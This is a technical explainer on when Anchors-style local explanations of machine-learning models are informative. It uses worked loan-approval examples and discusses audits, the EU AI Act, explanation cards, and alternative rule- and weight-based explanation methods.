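Suppose a bank has 10,000 loan applicants and its model approves Dana, who is one of them. Her anchor covers 2,000 applicants (20%) and predicts "approve". Fifty of the 2,000 (0.5% of all applicants) are recent immigrants, and the model rejects all of them. It approves the other 1,950, so the rule has a precision of 1,950/2,000 = 0.975 and passes the 95% threshold.

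Another model might refuse 50 people who meet the same rule but otherwise have nothing in common. Dana's anchor would have the same precision and coverage for both models, so nobody could tell from the anchor which model the bank uses.

The group doesn't have to be tiny. Suppose it makes up a share $g$ of the people the rule covers, and the model approves everyone else under the rule. The model can then refuse up to a share $0.05/g$ of the group without the precision dropping below 0.95.

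| Group's share of the people covered | Highest refusal rate in the group |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | 100% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |

In the last row, the model could refuse one woman in ten and no men, and the rule would still be an anchor for "approve". Anchors looks for the widest rule that passes, and wider rules can have more exceptions. A rule that covers 20% of the 10,000 applicants can have 100 exceptions, while one that covers 1% can have only five.

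### When an explanation is informative

Dana's bank is an instance of a general result in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. The reader of the explanation already knows the class of models, such as decision trees of depth three, and the prediction for one input $x_0$. The set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contains every model in the class that makes this prediction. The smaller set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ contains those for which the explanation is also correct. For an anchor, these are the models under which the rule has exactly the reported precision.

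If the two sets are identical, the explanation is trivial. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is trivial, although it is perfectly faithful to the model. An explanation that ignores the model, such as naming the applicant's largest value, is also trivial.

An explanation can rule out some models and still be useless. A decision tree's gradient (how fast its output changes as each feature changes) is zero almost everywhere, because the output is constant within each leaf. Learning that the gradient at $x_0$ is zero rules out only the trees with a cut exactly at $x_0$. For any finite sample of other people, the cut in each of these trees can be moved slightly without changing the predictions. Günther and colleagues therefore measure how flexible the remaining set of models is, rather than whether any models have been ruled out.

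Their measure is Rademacher complexity. Draw $n$ random inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, give each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by coin flip, and find the model in the class that fits these random labels best. The complexity is the average quality of the best fit over many draws:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is a score between −1 and 1, and the model approves if it is positive. A class with a single model has complexity 0, because coin flips agree with the model as often as they disagree, on average. A class with two models, "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone", has complexity of about 0.08 on 100 applicants, because one label is usually slightly more common than the other. A class that can fit any labels has the maximum complexity, 1, and knowing that a model belongs to it gives no information about the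 model's predictions for the sampled applicants.

An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$. This means the models that remain once a person knows the explanation are worse at fitting random labels than those that remain when the person knows only the prediction.

### Three results about anchors

If the model class contains decision trees of any size, an anchor with a precision below 1 is never informative. The proof constructs a tree that fits any random labels and still gives the rule its reported precision.

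Among 1,000 random applicants, about 200 satisfy Dana's rule, and the coin flips label about 100 of those "refuse". The tree puts a tiny box around each person with that label and refuses everyone inside it. If each box under the rule holds at most 0.005% of the population, the 100 boxes together hold at most 0.5%, the limit for a precision of 0.975. If they hold less than 0.5%, the tree also refuses people in another part of the rule's region, away from Dana and the sampled approvals, until the exceptions add up to exactly 0.5%. It approves everyone else.

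This tree fits all 1,000 labels, so the complexity is 1 both with and without the explanation. The same construction works for a million applicants, with smaller boxes, and for a precision of 0.999999. A stricter threshold therefore doesn't help unless it is exactly 1. A large enough tree can divide the remaining 5% of people among any number of places.

The proof fails if the tree has a limited number of cuts. Suppose the rule is "income between $30,000 and $70,000", incomes are spread evenly over that range, and the model approves an applicant who earns $50,000. If the rule's precision is 0.9, the model refuses people in a tenth of the range, or $4,000 of it. A tree with only one cut must make it at $34,000 or $66,000, so only two models are possible. Each also determines the prediction for everyone outside the rule. A tree of unlimited size could spread the refusals over 400 strips, each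 $10 wide, anywhere in the range.

Günther and colleagues prove that anchors are informative for every class of trees with a fixed maximum depth $K$, provided that $n$ is large enough. The proof places the sampled points close together inside the rule's region and alternates their labels so often that a tree needs all of its at most $2^K$ leaves to fit them. The tree then has no cuts left for the rest of the region, where the outermost points determine its predictions. This forces the precision away from the reported value. Therefore, no tree in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ can fit the labels, although some tree in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ can.

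An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 and a coverage above zero is always informative, even for trees of unlimited size. If all the sampled people satisfy the rule and the coin flips all come up "refuse", no model in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ can fit the labels. At 20% coverage, this has a probability of only $0.1^n$, but any probability above zero lowers the average.

For trees of unlimited size, a perfect rule with coverage $c$ lowers the complexity from 1 to $1-c/2$. With probability $c/2$, a sampled person satisfies the rule and gets the wrong label. The remaining models can at best give that person a score barely above zero, which adds nothing to the fit instead of 1. A rule with 20% coverage therefore lowers the complexity to 0.9, and one that covers one person in a thousand lowers it only to 0.9995. If the table contains an exact numerical value that no two people share, the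 full anchor has zero coverage and is trivial, because it only repeats the prediction.

### Is the worst case the right test?

Nobody seems to have published a reply to this analysis, but there are several reasons to be careful with it, some of which Günther and colleagues discuss.

The result covers the worst case. A clerk who predicts "approve" for every applicant under Dana's rule will be right 97.5% of the time on average, whichever model the bank uses. Without the rule, the clerk would know the prediction for only one person. The rule is therefore informative in the ordinary sense, but Rademacher complexity doesn't capture this because it depends only on the model that fits best, however contrived that model is. Fully grown trees do sometimes isolate single training records in their own leaves, but no bank would train a tree to isolate 100 arbitrary people.

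A measure of typical cases gives the anchor a high score. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes one that Dasgupta and co-authors proposed in 2022. It takes the inputs that share an explanation and calculates what fraction also share the prediction. If everyone who satisfies a rule shares that explanation, this fraction is the rule's precision. For Dana's bank, it is 0.975 whether the 50 refusals are scattered or all fall on immigrants, a difference that a regulator would want to see.

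The right test depends on what the user needs to decide. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats an explanation as extra information for someone who has a model's prediction for a new case but doesn't know the true answer. A precise average is enough for a manager who wants to forecast how many loans the bank will approve, but it is misleading for an immigrant who applies because they satisfy the rule.

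Günther and colleagues discuss a different objection, that a local explanation should give a reason for one decision and need not reveal anything about the rest of the model. They answer that all practical methods compute an explanation from the model's behaviour on other inputs, so the explanation must in turn narrow down what that behaviour could be. This is a good answer for anchors, which make an explicit claim about other inputs.

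Whether an anchor is informative also depends on the class of models that the person has in mind. The same anchor for the same decision tree can be informative to someone who knows that the tree has depth three and uninformative to someone who doesn't. Günther and colleagues intended this, because whether an explanation adds anything depends on what the person already knew. In practice, an applicant rarely knows anything about the class, and knowing it may not help much. For example, a model that adds up 50 trees of depth three is equivalent to a single tree of depth 150 at most, but that tree could have more than $10^{45}$ leaves, and the proof needs about as many sampled people as leaves.

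The negative result assumes continuous features, so that no two people are alike, but real tables often contain categories and rounded numbers. Take a rule that 262,144 equally likely inputs satisfy, like the one used to illustrate the solver's audit. At a precision of 0.975, the model can refuse about 6,550 of them. Any labels for a sample smaller than that are as easy to fit with the explanation as without it, so the anchor still isn't informative. It becomes informative only when the sample is large enough to contain more refusals than the rule allows. For a table with a few thousand rows, having discrete rather than continuous features therefore changes little in this example.

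Günther and colleagues also claim that uninformative explanations remain uninformative however many are combined, but this is not always true of anchors. Suppose the bank also reports a narrower rule, which adds the condition "over 40" to Dana's rule, covers 1,000 people and has a precision of 0.95. Each rule then has 50 exceptions, and everyone under the narrower rule is also under the wider one, so the exceptions are the same 50 people. Together, the rules show that the model approves all the other 1,000 people under the wider rule, who are 40 or younger. This works only if both precisions are exact. An error of one percentage point in the wider rule's precision would allow 20 more refusals among the younger applicants.

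Finally, the framework only classifies explanations as informative or not. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet measure how much information an explanation carries, or how simple a model has to be for its explanations to be useful in practice. A perfect rule that lowers the complexity to 0.9995 counts as informative, while a rule with a precision of 0.9999 that covers half the population does not, even though most users would prefer the second rule.

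### Consequences for audits

Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations give no tangible information unless the developer can vouch that the model is simple or that the explanation changes little between neighbouring inputs. They find it hard to imagine that such methods are suitable for audits, regulation or high-risk uses, including those under the European Union's AI Act. Their conclusion applies even when developers are honest, and the proofs assume that every explanation is computed exactly.

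The conclusion is justified for a regulator looking for discrimination, because an average over 2,000 people cannot show how the model treats 50 of them. But it goes too far for rules that a solver has confirmed have no exceptions. These rules have a precision of exactly 1, so they are informative by the framework's own standard if anyone satisfies them.

The problem is worse if the bank has something to hide. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, object to the common proposal that companies use post-hoc explanation algorithms to meet legal duties to explain their decisions. Many anchor rules are often equally valid for the same prediction, so a bank could choose to report one that doesn't mention immigration status.

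An auditor can't find the hidden group from Dana's explanation alone, but one who sees individual decisions has a much better chance. A random sample of about 600 applicants has a 95% chance of including at least one member of the group, and a sample of 2,000 would include ten on average. The auditor could also collect anchors for the refused applicants. For one of the 50, a rule that adds "recent immigrant" to Dana's conditions predicts "refuse" with a precision of 1. Dana's rule also covers the people this rule covers but makes the opposite prediction, so an auditor who compared the two would find the group at once.

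Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study audits in which an outside auditor or a group of users pools decisions and explanations and checks whether they are consistent. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes. Their finding is pessimistic because accurate local explanations typically need extremely small regions, which can shrink exponentially as the number of features grows, and checking a small region takes many records. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports this finding and presents results that apply directly to auditing anchors.

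To find 100 people who satisfy a rule, an auditor needs about 500 random records if the rule covers 20% of the population. The auditor needs about 9,100 if it covers 1.1%, the average for the neural network on the prisoner data in the 2018 experiments, and 100,000 if it covers 0.1%. An auditor who can query the model can instead invent records that satisfy the rule, but some of the exceptions to the rule found this way may describe people who could not exist.

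### The AI Act and explanation cards

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to clear and meaningful explanations. Under the 2026 amendment, Article 13 applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

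The 2025 paper left open whether extra information could make local explanations fit for such uses or whether regulators should abandon them. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue for the extra information. They propose that the provider attach a card to each explanation, listing the limits within which it holds and the conclusions a reader may draw. This would make the bank, rather than the applicant, responsible for avoiding a misreading.

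One of their cards explains why a decision tree trained on German credit data refused an applicant a loan. According to the card, the tree would approve the applicant with savings of 100 Deutschmarks or more, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job or in the number of dependants may alter the decision. They prove that such an explanation is informative if it holds throughout some region around the suggested change or around the applicant.

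The worked examples cover this kind of explanation and SHAP, but not anchors. An anchor already describes a region, so a card for Dana's rule would instead need to describe the people in that region whom the model refuses. The researchers argue that cards could help providers meet the Act's requirements, but nobody has yet tested that in a court or with a regulator. They also accept that a card will sometimes show only that an explanation supports no useful conclusion.

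### The tabular search has no theory of its own

All these results assume that the rule and its exact precision are known. They don't describe how the Anchors software handles a table, where it measures precision on altered copies of records. Each copy mixes two records, which breaks the link between the features in the rule and the other features.

Suppose a rule's only condition is "retired" and it covers 20% of applicants. The 2% of applicants who are over 80 are all retired, and the model refuses all of them but approves every other retired applicant. Among real retired applicants, one in ten is over 80, so the rule's precision is 0.90. The altered copies take their age from a random row, so only 2% of them are over 80, and the measured precision is 0.98. The search therefore accepts a rule with twice as many exceptions as the 95% threshold allows. The error can go the other way if the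 refused group is rarer among the people the rule covers than in the whole table.

For text, Lopardo and colleagues could prove which words the search prefers because word masking is a series of independent coin flips. A table's altered copies depend on its rows and on how the software divides its numbers into bins. In their 2023 paper, Lopardo and colleagues listed tabular data and images as future work. They mention that other researchers have instead changed the method, with one version that learns its intervals from the classes in the data and another, by Amoukou and Brunel, that needs no bins.

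No theory of the standard tabular search seems to have appeared since then. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the mathematics of methods that give each feature a weight, but does not cover rule-based explanations.

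## What to offer when no short rule exists

Researchers have published several ways to help a person whose prediction has no short anchor. An invented loan model helps show what each one achieves. The model gives one point for each of the last six monthly bills paid on time, two for a steady job and two for an income above $40,000. It approves anyone with nine or ten points. Eva, an applicant, earns $45,000 and has all ten points.

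Among the bank's applicants, 80% paid on time in any given month, 60% have a steady job, half earn more than $35,000 and a quarter earn more than $50,000. For simplicity, assume that these features are independent and that incomes between $35,000 and $50,000 are equally common. With quartile bins, a rule can require an income over $35,000 but not one over $40,000. The model refuses applicants who earn less than $40,000, and they make up one in six of those who earn more than $35,000. So no rule for Eva has a precision above 0.83, and reaching that takes seven conditions, covering her income, her job and five of the six bills.

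### Better conditions

If the bins had an edge at $40,000, Eva would have an anchor with six conditions: the job, the income and any four of the six bills. It would fail only for copies that missed both remaining bills, so its precision would be 0.96.

Software can learn these edges from the model's predictions. Delaunay tested a method called MDLP (minimum description length principle) in his doctoral thesis, *Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (2024), which includes work he published with co-authors in 2020. MDLP splits a feature's range at points where the predicted labels change, and adds a split only if it separates the labels well enough to justify another interval. The table shows results for a logistic regression model on two datasets, one of Titanic passengers and one of census records. The score combines precision and coverage, with a maximum of 1.

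| Bins | Titanic: conditions | Titanic: score | Census: conditions | Census: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four groups of equal size | 3.52 | 0.42 | 6.41 | 0.98 |
| ten groups of equal size | 4.72 | 0.33 | 7.89 | 0.66 |
| entropy (also uses the labels) | 3.52 | 0.42 | 8.23 | 0.66 |
| MDLP | 2.58 | 0.93 | 8.03 | 0.96 |

MDLP shortened the Titanic rules by about one condition. The Titanic figures are the same to two decimals for all four types of model that Delaunay tested, so they amount to one success rather than four. On the census data, plain quartiles gave shorter rules than MDLP for all four types. Even with better bins, the census rules averaged more than six conditions, although State and colleagues measured fewer than three with a smaller set of features.

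Delaunay lets a rule for text require that a word be absent, which could repair a rule such as "good" that also covers "not good". To limit the search, he considers at most 20 absent words, chosen from those that most often appear near the words of the text, and makes altered copies by adding some of them. For a tweet about getting caught in a downpour, the anchor for the predicted emoji required "downpour" to be present and "caring" to be absent.

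He compared this with word masking on ten texts from each of two datasets. On tweets, the scores rose from 0.27–0.44 to 0.82–0.95, but the rules became longer for three of the four models. On film reviews, masking scored higher for every model. The comparison is also uneven because copies made by adding words keep the whole original text. They test whether extra words would change the prediction, not whether the highlighted words are enough to keep it.

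Amoukou and Brunel do without bins in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*. For a set $S$ of features, they estimate the probability that people who share Eva's values for those features also share her prediction $y$:

$$\mathrm{SDP}_S=P(Y=y\mid X_S=x_S)$$

The method trains a random forest and passes Eva's record down each tree, following both branches wherever a tree splits on a feature outside $S$. It estimates the probability from the training records in the leaves her record reaches. Because these are real records, the estimate avoids the impossible people that Anchors creates by mixing rows. The method then finds the smallest set with a probability of at least 0.9 and widens each of its values into an interval, as long as every point in the resulting box still reaches 0.9.

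An anchor only has to meet its precision threshold on average, so it can include a range of incomes where the model always refuses, if that range is narrow enough. Amoukou and Brunel's box would stop at about $40,000.

The same idea works for models that predict a number if "a prediction close to it" replaces "the same prediction". In bike rental data, one rule predicts demand for 20 bikes at 6 a.m. on a working day. Together, the rules covered 78% of the test records, with an average error of 29 bikes, compared with 25 for the forest they explained.

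For classification, Amoukou and Brunel compared their rules with anchors on three datasets.

| Data | Anchors: average conditions | Anchors: longest | Anchors: coverage | Their rules: average conditions | Their rules: longest | Their rules: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 1.83 | 11 | 23% | 1.60 | 7 | 30% |
| Health survey | 1.80 | 16 | 31% | 1.30 | 7 | 41% |
| Staff turnover | 0.82 | 21 | 74% | 1.15 | 9 | 76% |

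The new rules and the anchors have similar average lengths, though on the staff turnover data the anchors are shorter, probably because many are empty. The new rules improve on anchors in the hard cases. On the health survey, only 4 of 997 new rules had more than five conditions, compared with 55 of 991 anchors.

Two things make this result less general. The search covers only the ten features the forest uses most, so it can't find a rule that uses more than ten. The models in the comparison were random forests, the same kind of model that produces the estimates. Amoukou and Brunel recommend the method mainly for data on which tree-based models work well, such as tables.

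A condition can also combine several features. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) describes rules with conditions on weighted sums, which can follow a sloping boundary. REASONX also handles such conditions. Eva's whole rule could then be "at least nine points", which covers every approved applicant. A majority vote over 101 features would need only the condition "more than half are yes". Parity would still have no short rule, because no weighted sum separates odd counts from even ones.

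However, a condition that adds up 101 features is short only if the weights are simple. LUX also takes a lot of computation, because each explanation requires SHAP values, a search for similar records and a clustering step. The paper warns that this could be a problem for data with many features and for text and images.

### Rules over concepts

A person would probably summarise Eva's bills as "pays on time". The rule "pays on time, steady job, income over $40,000" has three conditions, but its precision depends on how many missed bills "pays on time" allows. If it allows one in six, the rule has no exceptions and covers 16% of applicants, compared with 10% for the six-condition rule. If it allows two in six, the precision drops to 0.73.

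Liu, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *Beyond Attribution*, use a framework called UnCLE to build rules over concepts automatically. For a film review, a language model lists topics that a professional critic would connect with the review's sentiment, and these serve as the concepts. For a photograph, a segmentation model outlines the objects. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrites the text, or a diffusion model repaints parts of the image, to produce altered copies with some concepts present and others absent. Anchors searches for a rule as usual, but with concepts in place of words or superpixels.

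The quality of the rule depends on the quality of these copies. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite 250 sentences from each of four collections, ten times each, and used other models to check whether the rewrites had the requested concepts. Between 94.7% and 98.1% did, depending on the collection, and 98.1% of the altered photographs passed a similar check.

These rates are high, but a rule with a precision of 0.95 can fail on at most one copy in 20, and about one copy in 19 was faulty in the fake-news collection. For that collection and the film reviews, GPT-4o both extracted the concepts and judged the copies. The check also doesn't show whether the rewriting changed anything else that might affect the classifier.

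Across the models tested, using concepts raised anchors' average coverage by 11.2 percentage points and their precision by 13.0. For film reviews classified by BERT, coverage rose from 3.9% to 24.5%. For photographs classified by YOLOv8, coverage on one dataset rose from 16.2% to 23.6%, and precision from 84.3% to 96.7%. These percentages are again shares of altered copies, not of real reviews or photographs.

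Liu and colleagues also tested the rules on 18 graduate students. The students saw a photograph, the model's prediction and an explanation, then judged whether the model would give the same label to five altered versions of the photograph. When students who had seen a concept anchor answered yes, they were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 63.9% for a method that weights concepts. The improvement is modest, and 72% is well below the precision an anchor is supposed to have. The study did not include ordinary anchors. It also used only versions of the same photograph, so it doesn't show that people can apply a concept rule to a new photograph.

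Such a rule can reveal only what its vocabulary can describe. If a network recognises beagles by pixels along the border of a photograph, a vocabulary of objects cannot describe those pixels, and the rule may mention the dog instead. The generative model also adds running time. In a test that limited running time, LIME was more accurate under short limits, and the concept-based explanations were more accurate only under longer ones.

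### Weights instead of a rule

Eva's model adds up points, so the points explain it well. Together with her total, they show that the prediction would stay the same if she missed one bill but would change if she missed two or lost her job. But a single weight per dollar of income would suggest that earning $42,000 instead of $45,000 would lower her score, although the model treats both incomes the same.

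Weights work best where one straight boundary separates the two labels near the person. APE (Adapted Post-hoc Explanations), which *When Should We Use Linear Explanations?* (2022) introduced and Delaunay's thesis describes in detail, checks for this before it chooses an explanation:

1. It samples points around the person, narrowing or widening the region until it finds the closest one with a different label.
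2. It draws new points around that closest one, far enough out to include the person.
3. It tests whether the points with each label form a single cluster, and whether every point's nearest neighbour has the same label as the point.
4. If both tests succeed, it fits a linear model and widens the region as long as the model's accuracy does not fall. If not, it returns an anchor or a small decision tree, with one example of a different label from each cluster.

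For a 42-year-old woman in first class on the Titanic, the tests favoured feature weights, with her sex counting most towards the prediction that she survived. For a 25-year-old man in second class, they favoured a rule, "male and no children", for the prediction that he died.

Delaunay evaluated the tests on twelve tables and five types of model, with 100 records for each combination. Where the tests favoured weights, the linear model imitated the original with an average accuracy 0.124 higher than where they did not. Choosing between weights and a rule for each record gave an accuracy 0.21 higher than always using linear explanations.

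The linear model did worse on the census data. For boosted trees, its accuracy was 0.555 where the tests supported using it and 0.486 elsewhere. Guessing between two equally common labels would score about 0.5, so a favourable test does not guarantee a good explanation. The tests can also be too strict. For a neural network on a mortality dataset, they rejected weights for every record, although the linear models matched the network perfectly. The same could happen with Eva, because the refused applicants nearest to her may form separate groups, such as those without a job and those with a lower income.

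*Faithful to What?* reports that a linear model fitted to a neural network that predicts numbers can match the network closely and still miss what makes the network more accurate than simpler models. In several cases, the fitted linear models predicted the data worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

Another gap in APE is that it checks whether weights are suitable, but not whether a short rule exists. If it rejects weights, Anchors may still return a rule with nine conditions, as it did for the man in the census data. Delaunay acknowledges that the test cannot predict how well a rule will do, and leaves a test for rules to future work.

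The examples with a different label may be more useful to such a person. Eva would lose her approval if she lost her job, if her income fell to $40,000 or below, or if she missed any two bills. These three cases are easier to read than six conditions, and they cover every minimal change that would make the model refuse her.

### Reporting that no short rule exists

Software could show the best rule of each length instead of a single rule that may fall short of the threshold. With a bin edge at $40,000, Eva's report would look like this.

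| Conditions | Best rule | Precision | Coverage | Equally good rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | job, income | 0.66 | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | job, income, one bill | 0.74 | 20% | 6 |
| 4 | job, income, two bills | 0.82 | 16% | 15 |
| 5 | job, income, three bills | 0.90 | 13% | 20 |
| 6 | job, income, four bills | 0.96 | 10% | 15 |
| 7 | job, income, five bills | 1.00 | 8% | 6 |

No rule with five conditions or fewer reaches 0.95 precision. The last column shows users that 14 other six-condition rules would have done as well. A solver could confirm that the seven-condition rules have no exceptions.

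The number of equally good rules is sometimes available without extra computation. The exhaustive search that Lopardo and colleagues analyse collects all the rules that tie for shortest and most precise, then draws one at random. It could also print how many it collected.

Amoukou and Brunel also compute how often each feature appears across all the smallest sufficient sets. For Eva, the job and the income appear in all 15, so each gets a value of 1. Each bill appears in ten, so it gets 0.67. These eight values show which conditions she needs and which can replace one another, but not how many bills the rule requires. A model with 15 alternative rules of a different kind would give the same values if each feature appeared as often as it does here.

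A report of this kind shows Eva how specific her case is, but doesn't give her a reason for the decision. She would learn more if she also saw the points or the three ways to lose her approval.

To state that no short rule exists, software has to check every short rule. A census record with 12 features has 794 sets of at most four features. If each feature has one fixed bin, testing each set on 1,000 altered copies takes about 800,000 queries, which is practical for a fast model. Amoukou and Brunel's search examines every subset of its ten chosen features, so it could support such a statement about those ten. A review with 100 different words has about 4.1 million sets of at most four words, and testing them the same way would take more than four billion queries. For a text of that length, the software can report only that its search found no short rule.
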